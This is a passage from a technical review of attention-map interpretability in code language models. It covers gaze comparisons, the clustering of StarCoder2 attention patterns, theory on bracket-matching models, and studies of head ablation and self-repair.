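Researchers can also train a model's attention to resemble a programmer's. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model with a penalty for differences between its last-layer attention and the time programmers spent looking at each word. For programmers whose data it had not trained on, the model's correlations with gaze in three eye-tracking studies were 0.45, 0.25 and 0.48. The correlations between one participant and the others were 0.38, 0.21 and 0.53.

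Su and McMillan point out that beating the human figure doesn't make the model more human than the participants. Individual readers have quirks, so a model that learns the group's average can match the group better than any one member does. They also tested whether models could predict the order in which programmers look at words. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small commercial models, predicted the order poorly when the programmers were reading, and the fine-tuned model was only somewhat better.

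If a model was trained directly to match human attention, a human-looking attention map is no evidence that it reasons like a person. Wiegreffe and Pinter's misleading models were similarly trained to produce attention weights that differed from the original model's. Su and McMillan explicitly take no side on whether attention is an explanation.

### Why agreement can't settle the question

Comparing an attention map with programmers' gaze can test whether the map is plausible but not whether it is faithful, because the comparison doesn't measure what caused the model's output.

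The tasks used by Paltenghi and colleagues illustrate how an attention map can match programmers' gaze without showing how the model reasons. Many of the programs are standard exercises from a popular teaching website, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen them in training. Suppose a model answers a question about the Tower of Hanoi program by recognising the function name and recalling how the algorithm works. A developer would probably read the recursive calls instead. A map that highlighted those calls would match the developer's gaze but misrepresent the model's reasoning, since a faithful map would highlight the function name.

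The agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it may arise simply because informative names and repeated variables attract both programmers' gaze and models' attention, regardless of how either processes them afterwards. The strong results from CodeGen's first layers fit this explanation.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, since the model may work differently from programmers or the measure may have missed what the model used. Gaze is also an imperfect measure, because people can look at a line without thinking about it. Tests of faithfulness, such as the one proposed for LineVul, would be more direct. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem and says that these tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

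The distinction matters most when someone relies on the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. A programmer reviewing generated code is in a similar position to the judge if a familiar-looking heatmap makes them check the code less carefully.

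### Suggesting where to look

None of this matters much if the aim is to help people navigate code. An editor could use follow-up attention to highlight three lines related to the one under the cursor, and the programmer would see at once whether they were useful. Paltenghi and colleagues found that follow-up attention did better than simple rules such as suggesting nearby lines or other lines with the same token. It also takes fairly little computation, since the overlap was still 45.2% with ten generated tokens instead of a hundred. They suggest using the same scores to choose which parts of a large project to include in a model's prompt.

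Gaze data may also help build better models. *EyeLayer* (2026) adds human attention patterns to models that summarise code, and *EyeMulator* (2025) trains code models to mimic how programmers move between parts of a program. *EyeMulator* puts its comparison of attention maps in an appendix and relies mainly on how well the models perform.

We still lack evidence that the suggestions help developers navigate code. Paltenghi and colleagues measured whether follow-up attention predicted where developers looked, but about 30% of the developers' answers were wrong, so the next line a developer reads isn't always the one they should read. A direct test would highlight the suggested lines for some developers and compare how quickly and accurately they answer with developers who don't see the highlights.

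## StarCoder2: sorting the maps of up to 1,920 heads

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used software to sort millions of attention maps by shape, then asked what the shapes mean. Researchers who compare attention maps with syntax trees or programmers' gaze instead decide in advance what to look for. The maps came from StarCoder2, a family of open code models, and contained many recurring shapes, which carry some information about whether the model's output is right. It is still mostly unknown what the heads do with these shapes.

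### How many numbers there are

StarCoder2 comes in three sizes, with about 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which introduced the models, the smallest has 30 layers with 24 heads each, the middle one has 32 layers with 36 heads each, and the largest has 40 layers with 48 heads each. With the causal mask, a map of N tokens has N(N + 1)/2 weights.

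| | Maps per input | Weights at 256 tokens | Weights at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 720 | 24 million | 3.6 trillion |
| 7B | 1,152 | 38 million | 5.8 trillion |
| 15B | 1,920 | 63 million | 9.6 trillion |

Someone who gave each of the largest model's maps one second would need 32 minutes for a single input.

The last column is hypothetical for StarCoder2. A table in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists its maximum input as 16,384 tokens, with a sliding window that limits each token's attention to the most recent 4,096. The same table lists code models that accept 100,000 tokens or more. Such a model, with as many heads as the largest StarCoder2 and no sliding window, would produce about 19 terabytes of attention weights for one 100,000-token input, at two bytes per weight.

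Software usually doesn't hold the full table in memory. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a way to compute exact attention in small blocks without storing the large intermediate matrices, and fast software for running models now uses this kind of code. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a tool that records a model's internal values while it runs. It can capture the residual stream, queries, keys and values, but it can't capture the attention weights unless someone rewrites the attention code. A researcher who wants the maps therefore has to run a slower version of the model that stores them, and keep the inputs short. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge. Katzy and colleagues used 256-token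 inputs, or perhaps 25 lines of Java.

### Mining completions from real code

Interpretability researchers often write their own prompts to trigger one behaviour. Katzy and colleagues wanted real code, with its irrelevant context, so they used a parser to find comparable gaps in Java files. In the line `total += 5;`, the model might have to restore `total`, `+=`, `5` or the line break. They chose StarCoder2 because its training data is public, which let them test it on files outside that data.

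There were nine such tasks, covering identifiers, three kinds of literal value, three kinds of operator, closing brackets and line endings. A tenth masked a random stretch of code. The eleventh was a control that used 256 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary instead of code. Each task had 10,000 inputs. In every task except the control, the model had completed half of them correctly and half incorrectly. Across all eleven tasks, the largest model produced 211 million maps.

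### From a map to a cluster number

Attention sinks make these maps hard for software to learn from, because a few bright cells outweigh everything else. Katzy and colleagues took the natural logarithm of every weight to reduce this imbalance. In a row with the weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.004, the gap between the first two is 18 times the gap between the last two. The logarithms are −0.1, −3.0 and −5.5, so the gaps become nearly equal. When the researchers skipped this step, the network they trained produced corrupted reconstructions.

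The logarithm preserves the order of the weights. But it makes the difference between 0.0001 and 0.001 look as large as the difference between 0.1 and 1, even though weights as small as the first two may hardly affect the head's output. Some of the shapes it reveals could therefore consist largely of weights that make little difference to the model.

The network, called AP-MAE, is a masked autoencoder of the kind used for photographs. It treats a map as a greyscale image and cuts it into squares of 32 by 32 cells. Leaving out the empty upper triangle gives 36 squares. Training hides half of them, and the network fills them in from the rest. For example, a diagonal stripe that enters a hidden square at one corner probably leaves at the opposite one. Nobody specifies in advance which shapes the network should detect. Training used 72 million maps, all from correct completions, and took under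 100 GPU hours.

A network trained on maps from one StarCoder2 model could also reconstruct maps from the others. Its error rose by 5–10% when it moved between the two smaller models and by roughly 20–40% when the largest model was involved. This suggests that the three models' maps have many shapes in common, though the models also share a design and much of their training.

Once trained, AP-MAE summarises each map as 512 numbers. Comparing all 211 million summaries was not feasible, so Katzy and colleagues clustered each head's summaries separately. They reduced each of a head's roughly 110,000 summaries to eight numbers, then grouped those that lay close together. This gave every head a cluster number for every input.

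Because of this shortcut, cluster 3 in one head is unrelated to cluster 3 in another. The number of clusters shows how varied a single head's maps are, but adding up the clusters doesn't give the number of distinct shapes in the whole model. Most heads in the 3B model had only a few clusters. The 7B model had many more heads with varied maps, especially in later layers, but the 15B model had fewer than the 7B, so variety didn't simply grow with model size.

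### Diagonals, stripes and squares

Katzy and colleagues show five example clusters. One has a strong diagonal, where tokens attend mostly to the few tokens before them, with weaker and stronger bands further out. Others have vertical stripes, which appear when many tokens attend to the same one. In two, small squares with bright diagonals repeat across the map at different sizes. The researchers had not seen these squares described before.

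On random tokens, most of this structure disappeared, including the squares. The most recognisable remaining map resembled the diagonal cluster. Katzy and colleagues therefore suggest that squares may be a sign of heads doing meaningful computation.

The random-token control shows that the squares depend on the input, which rules out heads whose maps look the same for every input. It doesn't show what the squares depend on, because random tokens differ from Java in almost every way, including how often they repeat. StarCoder2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so 256 random draws contain fewer than one pair of identical tokens on average, and about half of the inputs contain none. A Java file repeats its semicolons, brackets and variable names constantly. If the squares come from repeated tokens or from lines of similar layout, they would vanish on random tokens even if they had no role in the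 completion. Shuffling the tokens of a real file would be a better control, since it destroys the grammar but keeps the repetition.

The same reasoning casts doubt on Katzy and colleagues' comparison of the diagonal to an induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A head that attends to the last few tokens would also produce a bright diagonal, and would still do so on random input, where there are almost no repeats for an induction head to use. The similar map in the noise condition fits this simpler explanation better, but only a test of whether the head copies would settle which explanation is right.

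Maps with similar shapes can also land in different clusters. This happened to the two examples with squares because AP-MAE processes the whole image, so a change in the size or number of squares can outweigh the maps' similarities. Katzy and colleagues suggest that a simpler network, designed to detect small motifs anywhere in an image, might do better.

### Can the clusters predict mistakes?

Next, the researchers trained a classifier for each task to predict whether the model's completion was correct. Its input was one cluster number per head (720 to 1,920 numbers), without the right answer. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers reached 55–70%.

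Accuracy was highest for line endings in the 15B model, at just over 70%. For identifiers, strings and true-or-false values, it was between 55% and 60%, about the same as for random stretches of code. So the attention maps contain information about correctness, but only a little for most tasks. The paper doesn't compare these figures with predictions based on the probability StarCoder2 assigns to its answer, so it's unclear whether the maps add anything to what the model already computes.

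Even 70% accuracy would be of limited use outside a balanced sample. Suppose a model completes 900 of 1,000 lines correctly, and the classifier correctly labels 70% of the good completions and 70% of the bad ones. It would flag 70 of the 100 mistakes along with 270 correct completions, so about four in five warnings would be false.

The prediction also shows only that maps and errors are correlated. Some kinds of Java code are harder to complete than others, and they may produce different maps for reasons unrelated to the mistake. A classifier that recognised difficult code from its maps would beat 50% even if no head caused an error.

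### Switching heads off

Katzy and colleagues then used SHAP values to estimate how much each head's cluster number contributed to the classifier's decisions. A small number of heads mattered for each task, and they differed between tasks. The researchers then set the output of selected heads to zero and reran 1,000 completions the model had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. They zeroed between one and 800 heads, chosen from those with the most positive SHAP values (associated with correct completions), the most negative, or values near zero, and compared the results with those from zeroing random heads.

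Removing a few of the high-scoring heads improved accuracy. On line endings, the 15B model gained up to a net 271 correct completions (mistakes repaired minus correct answers lost). On strings, the largest net gain was 112, in the 3B model. Removing many more heads caused a sudden collapse, in which every correct completion became wrong and no wrong one became right. In the 3B model, which has 720 heads, the collapse on strings came after removing 200 heads with positive values or 100 with negative values. On line endings, it came after removing 400 with positive values or 200 with negative values. When the removed heads were random or had values near zero, accuracy declined gradually.

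That last comparison is the paper's best evidence that the clusters are meaningful. If the collapse came only from removing that many heads, removing the same number at random should have caused it too. However, the classifier didn't predict whether removing heads would help or hurt. Removing a few heads whose patterns were associated with correct completions improved the results, and so did removing heads whose patterns were associated with mistakes. The SHAP values seem to find heads that matter for a task without showing whether they help.

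The paper's abstract presents the gain on line endings as an increase in accuracy of 13.6%. This is 271 divided by the 2,000 test cases, or 13.55%, so accuracy on those cases went from 50% to about 63.6%. The starting point of 50% is a product of the sampling. If a model is normally right in a share a of cases, and the intervention repairs a share r of its mistakes while breaking a share b of its correct answers, accuracy changes by:

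$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,b$$

In the test, a was 0.5, so repairs and losses counted equally. In ordinary use the model is usually right more than half the time, which leaves fewer mistakes to repair and more correct answers to lose. The paper's text gives only the net figure of 271, which different combinations of repairs and losses could produce. The table gives results for three of these combinations, using a hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time.

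| Mistakes repaired, of 1,000 | Correct answers lost, of 1,000 | Net gain in the test | Change at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 | 0 | 271 | +2.7 points |
| 305 | 34 | 271 | about 0 |
| 371 | 100 | 271 | −5.3 points |

So the same test result could mean a small improvement or a clear loss. The figure of 271 is also the best across tasks, models and numbers of heads, and picking the best of many results tends to overstate the effect.

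Accuracy on line endings is particularly easy to improve by accident. The right answer is always a line break, so any change that makes StarCoder2 more likely to predict one will fix many mistakes and lose few correct answers, even if the model is no better at predicting where lines end. Running the same intervention at places where the line should continue would show whether this happened, but Katzy and colleagues don't report such a test.

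They suspect that the model contains several competing mechanisms for the same task, that removing a few heads reduces the conflict between them, and that collapse comes when the last mechanism breaks, but they say this needs more research. Some heads plausibly do harm, since one CodeLlama head favours two closing parentheses even when the code needs more, but the StarCoder2 experiment didn't identify any mechanism.

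Zeroing a head can't by itself show what information the head carries. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) searched three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for attention heads that hold a specific operation. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three, removing a small set of heads made the model worse at adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the output of the leading head at the prompt undid 82% of the damage. If that head carried the instruction to add, moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control that used the same operation in both prompts raised it by 1.34. The head mattered and carried general information about the prompt, but there was no sign that it carried the instruction to add.

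Another problem for attention maps is that zeroing a head removes everything it contributes. The collapse shows that StarCoder2 depends on those heads, but not that it depends on the patterns the researchers used to select them.

### Recurring patterns and understood patterns

Clear patterns are common in a large code model if "clear" means that a shape recurs across many inputs, and AP-MAE can find such patterns with little compute. But Katzy and colleagues didn't establish what any of the patterns do, and they don't claim to have. They write that their method should "identify patterns rather than provide explicit explanations", and recommend it for choosing which heads deserve closer study.

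The squares show how different the two meanings are. So far, we know only that the squares appear in the attention maps and are absent when the input is noise. To understand them, we would first have to find out what their edges correspond to, which might be lines, statements or repeated calls. Then we would have to work out what the head carries between those tokens, and check that disturbing the pattern changes the completion in the way the explanation predicts.

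Some shapes may appear in attention maps without serving a function. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* offers a general mathematical explanation for diagonals, sinks and other familiar patterns. This kind of explanation can show why many heads have a diagonal without showing what the diagonal does in any one of them. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, calls "understanding why models attend where they do" the core remaining problem.

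### Has anyone counted the readable heads?

No one appears to have measured what share of a large code model's attention heads people can understand. The closest attempts concern general language models and use different definitions of understanding.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) count a head as explained if one of their short programs reproduces its map. A language model wrote the programs after seeing examples of each head's strongest weights. The score for a program is the overlap between its predicted map Â and the real map A:

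$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

The best program for each head scored an average of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Sinks inflate these scores. If a head always gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest over the text, a program that puts everything on the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%, while missing everything else the head does. Programs of roughly this kind fitted a substantial share of GPT-2's heads.

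Hayes and colleagues also ran a test that zeroing can't replace, swapping a head's real map for the program's prediction and leaving the rest of the head in place. With 30–40% of the heads replaced, starting with the best-fitting ones, the models answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Giving only 5–10% of the heads programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, so the patterns matter. But for many of the best-fitting heads, deleting them was about as harmless as replacing them. In GPT-2, the two had nearly the same effect until about half the heads had been deleted or replaced. The 30–40% therefore includes many heads that barely mattered for these tasks, and the researchers write that "no model's attention heads are fully characterized".

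*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) reports a higher share, 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, without using attention maps. Elhelo and Geva used each head's parameters to work out which output tokens it would promote if it attended to a given token. A head that turns "France" into "Paris" and "Egypt" into "Cairo" evidently maps countries to capitals. GPT-4o then described any regularity it found in each head's strongest pairs. The descriptions have some causal support. In one model, removing the heads that scored highest for capitals cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. But the descriptions only cover what a head promotes when it attends to a token. They don't cover where it attends, which AP-MAE records.

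## Matching brackets: many possible maps and many contributing parts

A large model's attention maps may be hard to read for two reasons that better tools would not remove. Many different maps may work equally well for the same task, so training would not favour one that people would recognise. And so many parts of the model may contribute to a prediction that no single map accounts for it. Closing brackets is a good test of both ideas because it requires little besides keeping track of structure, and the right answer is always clear.

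### The map a person would expect

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on bounded Dyck languages. A Dyck language consists of all sequences of brackets that close in the right order, so `[()]` belongs to it and `([)]` does not. In a bounded Dyck language, the depth, which is the number of brackets still open at any point, never exceeds a fixed limit. The main experiments used two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four.

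The usual way to check such a sequence is with a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of a pile, and the top one comes off when its partner arrives. Only the bracket on top determines which closing bracket may come next. A head that worked like this would always attend to the most recent bracket that is still open:

| Current token | Brackets still open | Token that should get the weight |
|---|---|---|
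| 1: `[` | `[` | 1 |
| 2: `(` | `[` `(` | 2 |
| 3: `)` | `[` | 1 |
| 4: `(` | `[` `(` | 4 |
| 5: `)` | `[` | 1 |

Earlier researchers had seen such stack-like attention maps in trained transformers, and others had worked out parameters that would produce them. Wen and colleagues asked whether these maps are typical.

### Why other maps work too

Their main theorem concerns models with two layers. It assumes that the first layer computes the type and depth of every bracket and passes only these to the second layer. The second layer then has to identify which bracket is still open.

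Suppose the sequence so far is `[()`, and the value vectors in the second layer are (1, 0) for `[`, (0, 1) for `(`, (0, −1) for `)` and (0, 0) for the start marker. Three very different rows of attention weights then lead to the same conclusion:

| Row of the map | Start | `[` | `(` | `)` | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.25, 0) |
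| Mostly on the closed pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.1, 0) |

The model then rescales each output to a standard length. All three become (1, 0), which means that a square bracket is open. The last row puts 80% of its weight on two brackets that don't affect the answer, because their values cancel out. In the full construction, every combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, so different pairs don't interfere with each other.

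The theorem gives the general condition for this cancellation. If s(q, k) is the attention score of token k in the row of token q, then for every matching pair and any two closing brackets q and q′:

$$s(q,\text{open})-s(q,\text{close})=s(q',\text{open})-s(q',\text{close})$$

Softmax turns a fixed difference in scores into a fixed ratio of weights, so the condition means that the two brackets of a pair always receive weights in the same ratio. If a closing bracket always gets half the weight of its partner, the two contributions cancel when its value vector is twice as long as its partner's and points the opposite way.

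Wen and colleagues prove that a model of this kind must meet the condition to make the best possible predictions at every sequence length. If a matched pair left a small remainder in the output instead of cancelling out, inserting that pair a thousand times would make the remainder a thousand times as large. After rescaling, the remainder would outweigh the contribution of the bracket that is still open, and the model could no longer predict the next closing bracket. So the remainder must be exactly zero. A similar result for models that only need to handle sequences up to a certain length allows a small remainder, which must shrink as that length grows.

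The condition is also sufficient, provided the feed-forward part after the attention is large enough to decode the result. It does not determine which pairs receive more weight, so the map can be almost random in other respects. A model can even give equal weight to every token in both layers, which produces the same map for any sequence of a given length. This requires a start marker, because without one a sequence and the same sequence written twice would produce identical averages. Models trained with attention fixed in this way exceeded 99% accuracy.

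*On Identifiability in Transformers* had already shown that many sets of attention weights can give the same output for one input. The new result is stronger because the alternative maps come from complete models that work on every sequence. However, the theorem assumes that the first layer has already calculated the depths, which is a good part of matching brackets. It shows that the second layer's map need not reveal how the model matches brackets, but it doesn't show that the whole model is impossible to understand. Wen and colleagues say their results don't rule out tracing the mechanism of a particular model.

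### Different maps from different random seeds

To see which of the theorem's possible models training actually produces, Wen and colleagues trained many two-layer models with one head per layer, varying only the random initial weights. The models predicted the last closing bracket of a sequence correctly at least 97% of the time, but their second-layer attention maps were usually not stack-like.

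To measure how much two maps differ, the researchers subtracted one from the other, squared every entry and added up the results. The table gives the average difference between models with different seeds.

| | Trained on complete sequences | Trained on unfinished sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, with position information | 2.20 | 11.92 |
| Ordinary model, without position information | 2.27 | 14.51 |
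| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 | 0.34 |

On the complete sequences, the ordinary models' maps had a difference score of 2.20, close to the average of 2.85 for two maps filled with random weights. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that different seeds lead to very different maps. But random weights are spread thinly over each row, so two random maps are fairly similar by this measure. Two maps that put each row's whole weight on different tokens would differ by about 30 on the 16-bracket test sequence. The models' maps therefore vary about as much as random ones do, but much less than they could. The evidence from unfinished sequences is more striking, because some models attended mostly to the current token and others mostly to the start of the sequence, much as heads do when they use the first token as a sink.

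In the last row of the table, restricted models trained from different seeds learned nearly the same map. A simple reading of the theorem would not predict this, because the theorem covers these models and allows them almost any map. Wen and colleagues suspect that the restriction leaves training with less room to vary. Changing the learning rate, or how the first layer represents type and depth, still changed the maps considerably, and most of them were not stack-like either.

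Adding a layer didn't make the maps more consistent. In three-layer models with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, the average difference between maps from different seeds was 0.07 in the first layer, where attention was nearly uniform, but 5.1 in the second and 24.1 in the third. Random maps would have differed by 3.3.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected, among other things, that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights did not come from any trained model. These experiments answer that objection because ordinary training produced the alternatives, with no attempt to mislead anyone.

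The models were much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. The theorem suggests that this is because any remainder from matched pairs builds up over a long sequence. During training, Wen and colleagues therefore placed a nest of completed brackets, such as `[[]]`, in front of a sequence and penalised the model if its predictions for the rest changed. The penalty made matched pairs cancel out more exactly and improved accuracy on long sequences. It acts on the predictions and doesn't favour any particular map, so a model that handles long sequences better won't necessarily have maps that are easier to read.

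Maps that look readable can also be misleading. A four-layer model trained only to copy its input reached over 96% accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets, and another gave no attention to one type of bracket. Neither pattern is related to copying, which the model can do without attention because the residual stream already carries each token forward. Someone who didn't know the task might easily conclude from these maps that the model was parsing brackets.

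### How much each part contributes to a parenthesis

The Dyck models had only one head per layer, so they can't show how a large model divides up the work. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied this in seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was a comment and an unfinished line of Python, such as `print(str(str(819`, which needs three closing parentheses. All seven models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model only has to choose the right token.

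The model multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Because the residual stream is a running total, Rai and colleagues could multiply the output of each head and each feed-forward neuron by this matrix separately, which shows how much each one directly raises or lowers every token's score. (A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward layer, which always adds the same vector but multiplies it by a number that depends on the input.)

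A head counts as correct on a prompt if it scores the right token highest among the four parenthesis tokens. Rai and colleagues treat a head or neuron as part of a "sound" mechanism if it is correct at least 70% of the time for more than one number of closing parentheses. Heads and neurons that add noise by raising the scores of wrong tokens belong to "faulty" mechanisms. Requiring success on more than one number excludes a head that favours a single `)` on every prompt, which would always be correct when one parenthesis is needed, without responding to the code.

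The table shows each whole model's percent accuracy when three or four parentheses were needed, and how many of its heads reached 70%. All seven models were almost perfect with one or two parentheses.

| | Three needed | Four needed | Total heads | Reliable for one number only | Reliable for several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 0 | 144 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93 | 0 | 384 | 10 | 2 |
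| GPT-2 Large | 88 | 0 | 720 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 1 | 1,024 | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98 | 87 | 1,024 | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 83 | 1,024 | 23 | 4 |

GPT-2 XL never produced three parentheses when it should have, but one of its heads was reliable for one, two and three. In CodeLlama, one head in layer 30 was right almost every time for all four numbers, while the whole model averaged 96%. The correct answer was therefore present in these models, but other contributions outweighed it. One such contribution may come from the CodeLlama head mentioned earlier that favours two parentheses.

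Neurons are more limited than heads because each can only add or subtract the same vector. A neuron can therefore favour one group of tokens when its multiplier is positive and another when it is negative. For example, a neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama raises the score of `)` when its multiplier is negative and the scores of both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive. When either of those two is the right token, the neuron also raises the score of the wrong one. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion, and they found it almost everywhere. Some heads and neurons nearly always raised the right token's score, but none raised a token's score only when that token was right.

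A made-up example shows how this can lead to an error. Suppose a line needs three parentheses:

| | Score for `))` | Score for `)))` |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable heads | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Total with the reliable heads doubled | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The model chooses `))` although its reliable heads clearly favour `)))`. Doubling their output corrects the mistake without giving the model any new information.

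### What the best head's map shows

The best CodeLlama head has a fairly clear attention map. According to Rai and colleagues, it attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open, which is `print` in all four kinds of prompt. An unreliable head in the same layer puts most of its weight on the start marker and spreads the rest over many tokens.

The map's main feature, the large weight on `print`, can't explain how the head chooses between one parenthesis and four, even though the map looks at first like a readable picture of a head that solves the task. The causal mask prevents the vector at `print` from containing anything about the code that follows, so for a given number to print, the vector is the same whether the line goes on to open one parenthesis or four. The information about how many are open must come from the tokens with smaller weights, which a viewer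 who concentrated on the brightest cell would miss.

The prompts are also simpler than a Dyck language. None of them contains a closing parenthesis, so the right answer is always the number of opening parentheses. On these prompts, a head that counted `str` tokens would do as well as one that matched brackets.

### Strengthening the reliable heads

To test whether faulty mechanisms were outweighing sound ones, Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening the top ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% for both three and four parentheses, and five heads were enough for three parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% in every case except GPT-2 Small with four parentheses. That exception remains unexplained, since GPT-2 Small had as many accurate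 heads for that case as GPT-2 Medium, where the method worked.

Strengthening these heads gives much better evidence than the scores alone, because it changes the model and improves its predictions. The method strengthened the same heads for every prompt, and accuracy with one or two parentheses stayed near 100%, so it did not simply make the models produce more parentheses. Strengthening neurons instead had little effect in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening even 60 neurons made no difference with three parentheses.

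The jump from 0% to 100% is still weak evidence about ordinary programming. The test prompts differed from those used to choose the heads only in the number to be printed, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such synthetic data may exaggerate the effect. On HumanEval, strengthening 20 heads raised the number of problems Llama2 solved from 19 to 28, but Pythia solved only one more and CodeLlama solved one fewer. Strengthening more than 20 heads made Pythia and CodeLlama slightly worse.

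Different sets of heads can fix the same errors. Rai and colleagues also ranked heads in a second way, by replacing each head's output with its output from a prompt that needed a different number of parentheses, then measuring the effect on the answer. In Pythia, the two rankings led to two sets of four heads with no head in common, and strengthening either set raised accuracy to about 100%. The attention maps of one set would seem to explain fully how to fix the errors, without showing that the other set existed.

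### When other heads take over

Researchers first saw attention heads take over the work of other heads in GPT-2 Small. They were studying sentences such as "When Ann and Bob met, Bob gave the keys to", which the model should continue with the indirect object, "Ann". Some heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end. When the researchers removed them, other heads in later layers, now called backup heads, began to copy it instead.

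McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts and measured how the later layers changed. When they did this to layer 18 in one example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. Some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the model's leading answer lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost score.

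One possible explanation for backup heads was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model and so might teach the rest to compensate. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, which ruled it out as a general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They calculated the repair as the difference between two changes in the right token's score:

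$$\text{repair}=\Delta\,\text{score}-\Delta\,\text{direct contribution}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and replacing its output with output from unrelated text removes all of that. If the final score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such repairs in models of several sizes and families, mainly in later layers. But the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes there was almost no repair, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

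Some of this repair doesn't involve backup heads. Before calculating the final scores, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone restores about 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication. Setting a head's output to zero, as in the StarCoder2 experiment, can make this effect especially strong. For one head they examined closely, zeroing the output amplified what remained on every token tested, compared with 91% of tokens when they replaced the output with output from other text.

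The name "backup head" may also be misleading. On ordinary text, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small sometimes copy names even when no head has been removed. Rushing and Nanda hypothesize that several heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earliest one normally copies the name and cancels the signal. They also note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

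An ablation with little effect therefore doesn't prove an attention map wrong. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the more important parts of a network are more likely to have replacements. Researchers can isolate a head's direct contribution by removing the head while freezing the later layers and the final rescaling. This measures what the head does in the intact model, but not whether the model can work without it.

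Ablation is still useful because the model usually repairs only part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts of a model tend to matter far more than the rest. If a head's true effect is 50 times that of a typical head, it still stands out after the model has repaired 70% of the damage. Heads with moderate effects are the most likely to be misjudged.

### How few heads are enough?

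The same experiments with parentheses provide the strongest evidence against the idea that predictions depend on many parts. To find the circuit for each case, Rai and colleagues kept the most important heads as they were and replaced the output of all the others with output from a prompt that needed a different answer. The table shows how many heads they had to keep to preserve at least 90% of the original effect on the right token's score. A head counts separately at each position in the text, and a dash means the model was never right.

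| | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| CodeLlama-7b | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

CodeLlama needs only five of these head positions to choose three parentheses, few enough for a person to study one by one. Large models therefore don't always spread a task over thousands of parts. A Python model trained to have very few connections also contains a compact circuit for counting brackets.

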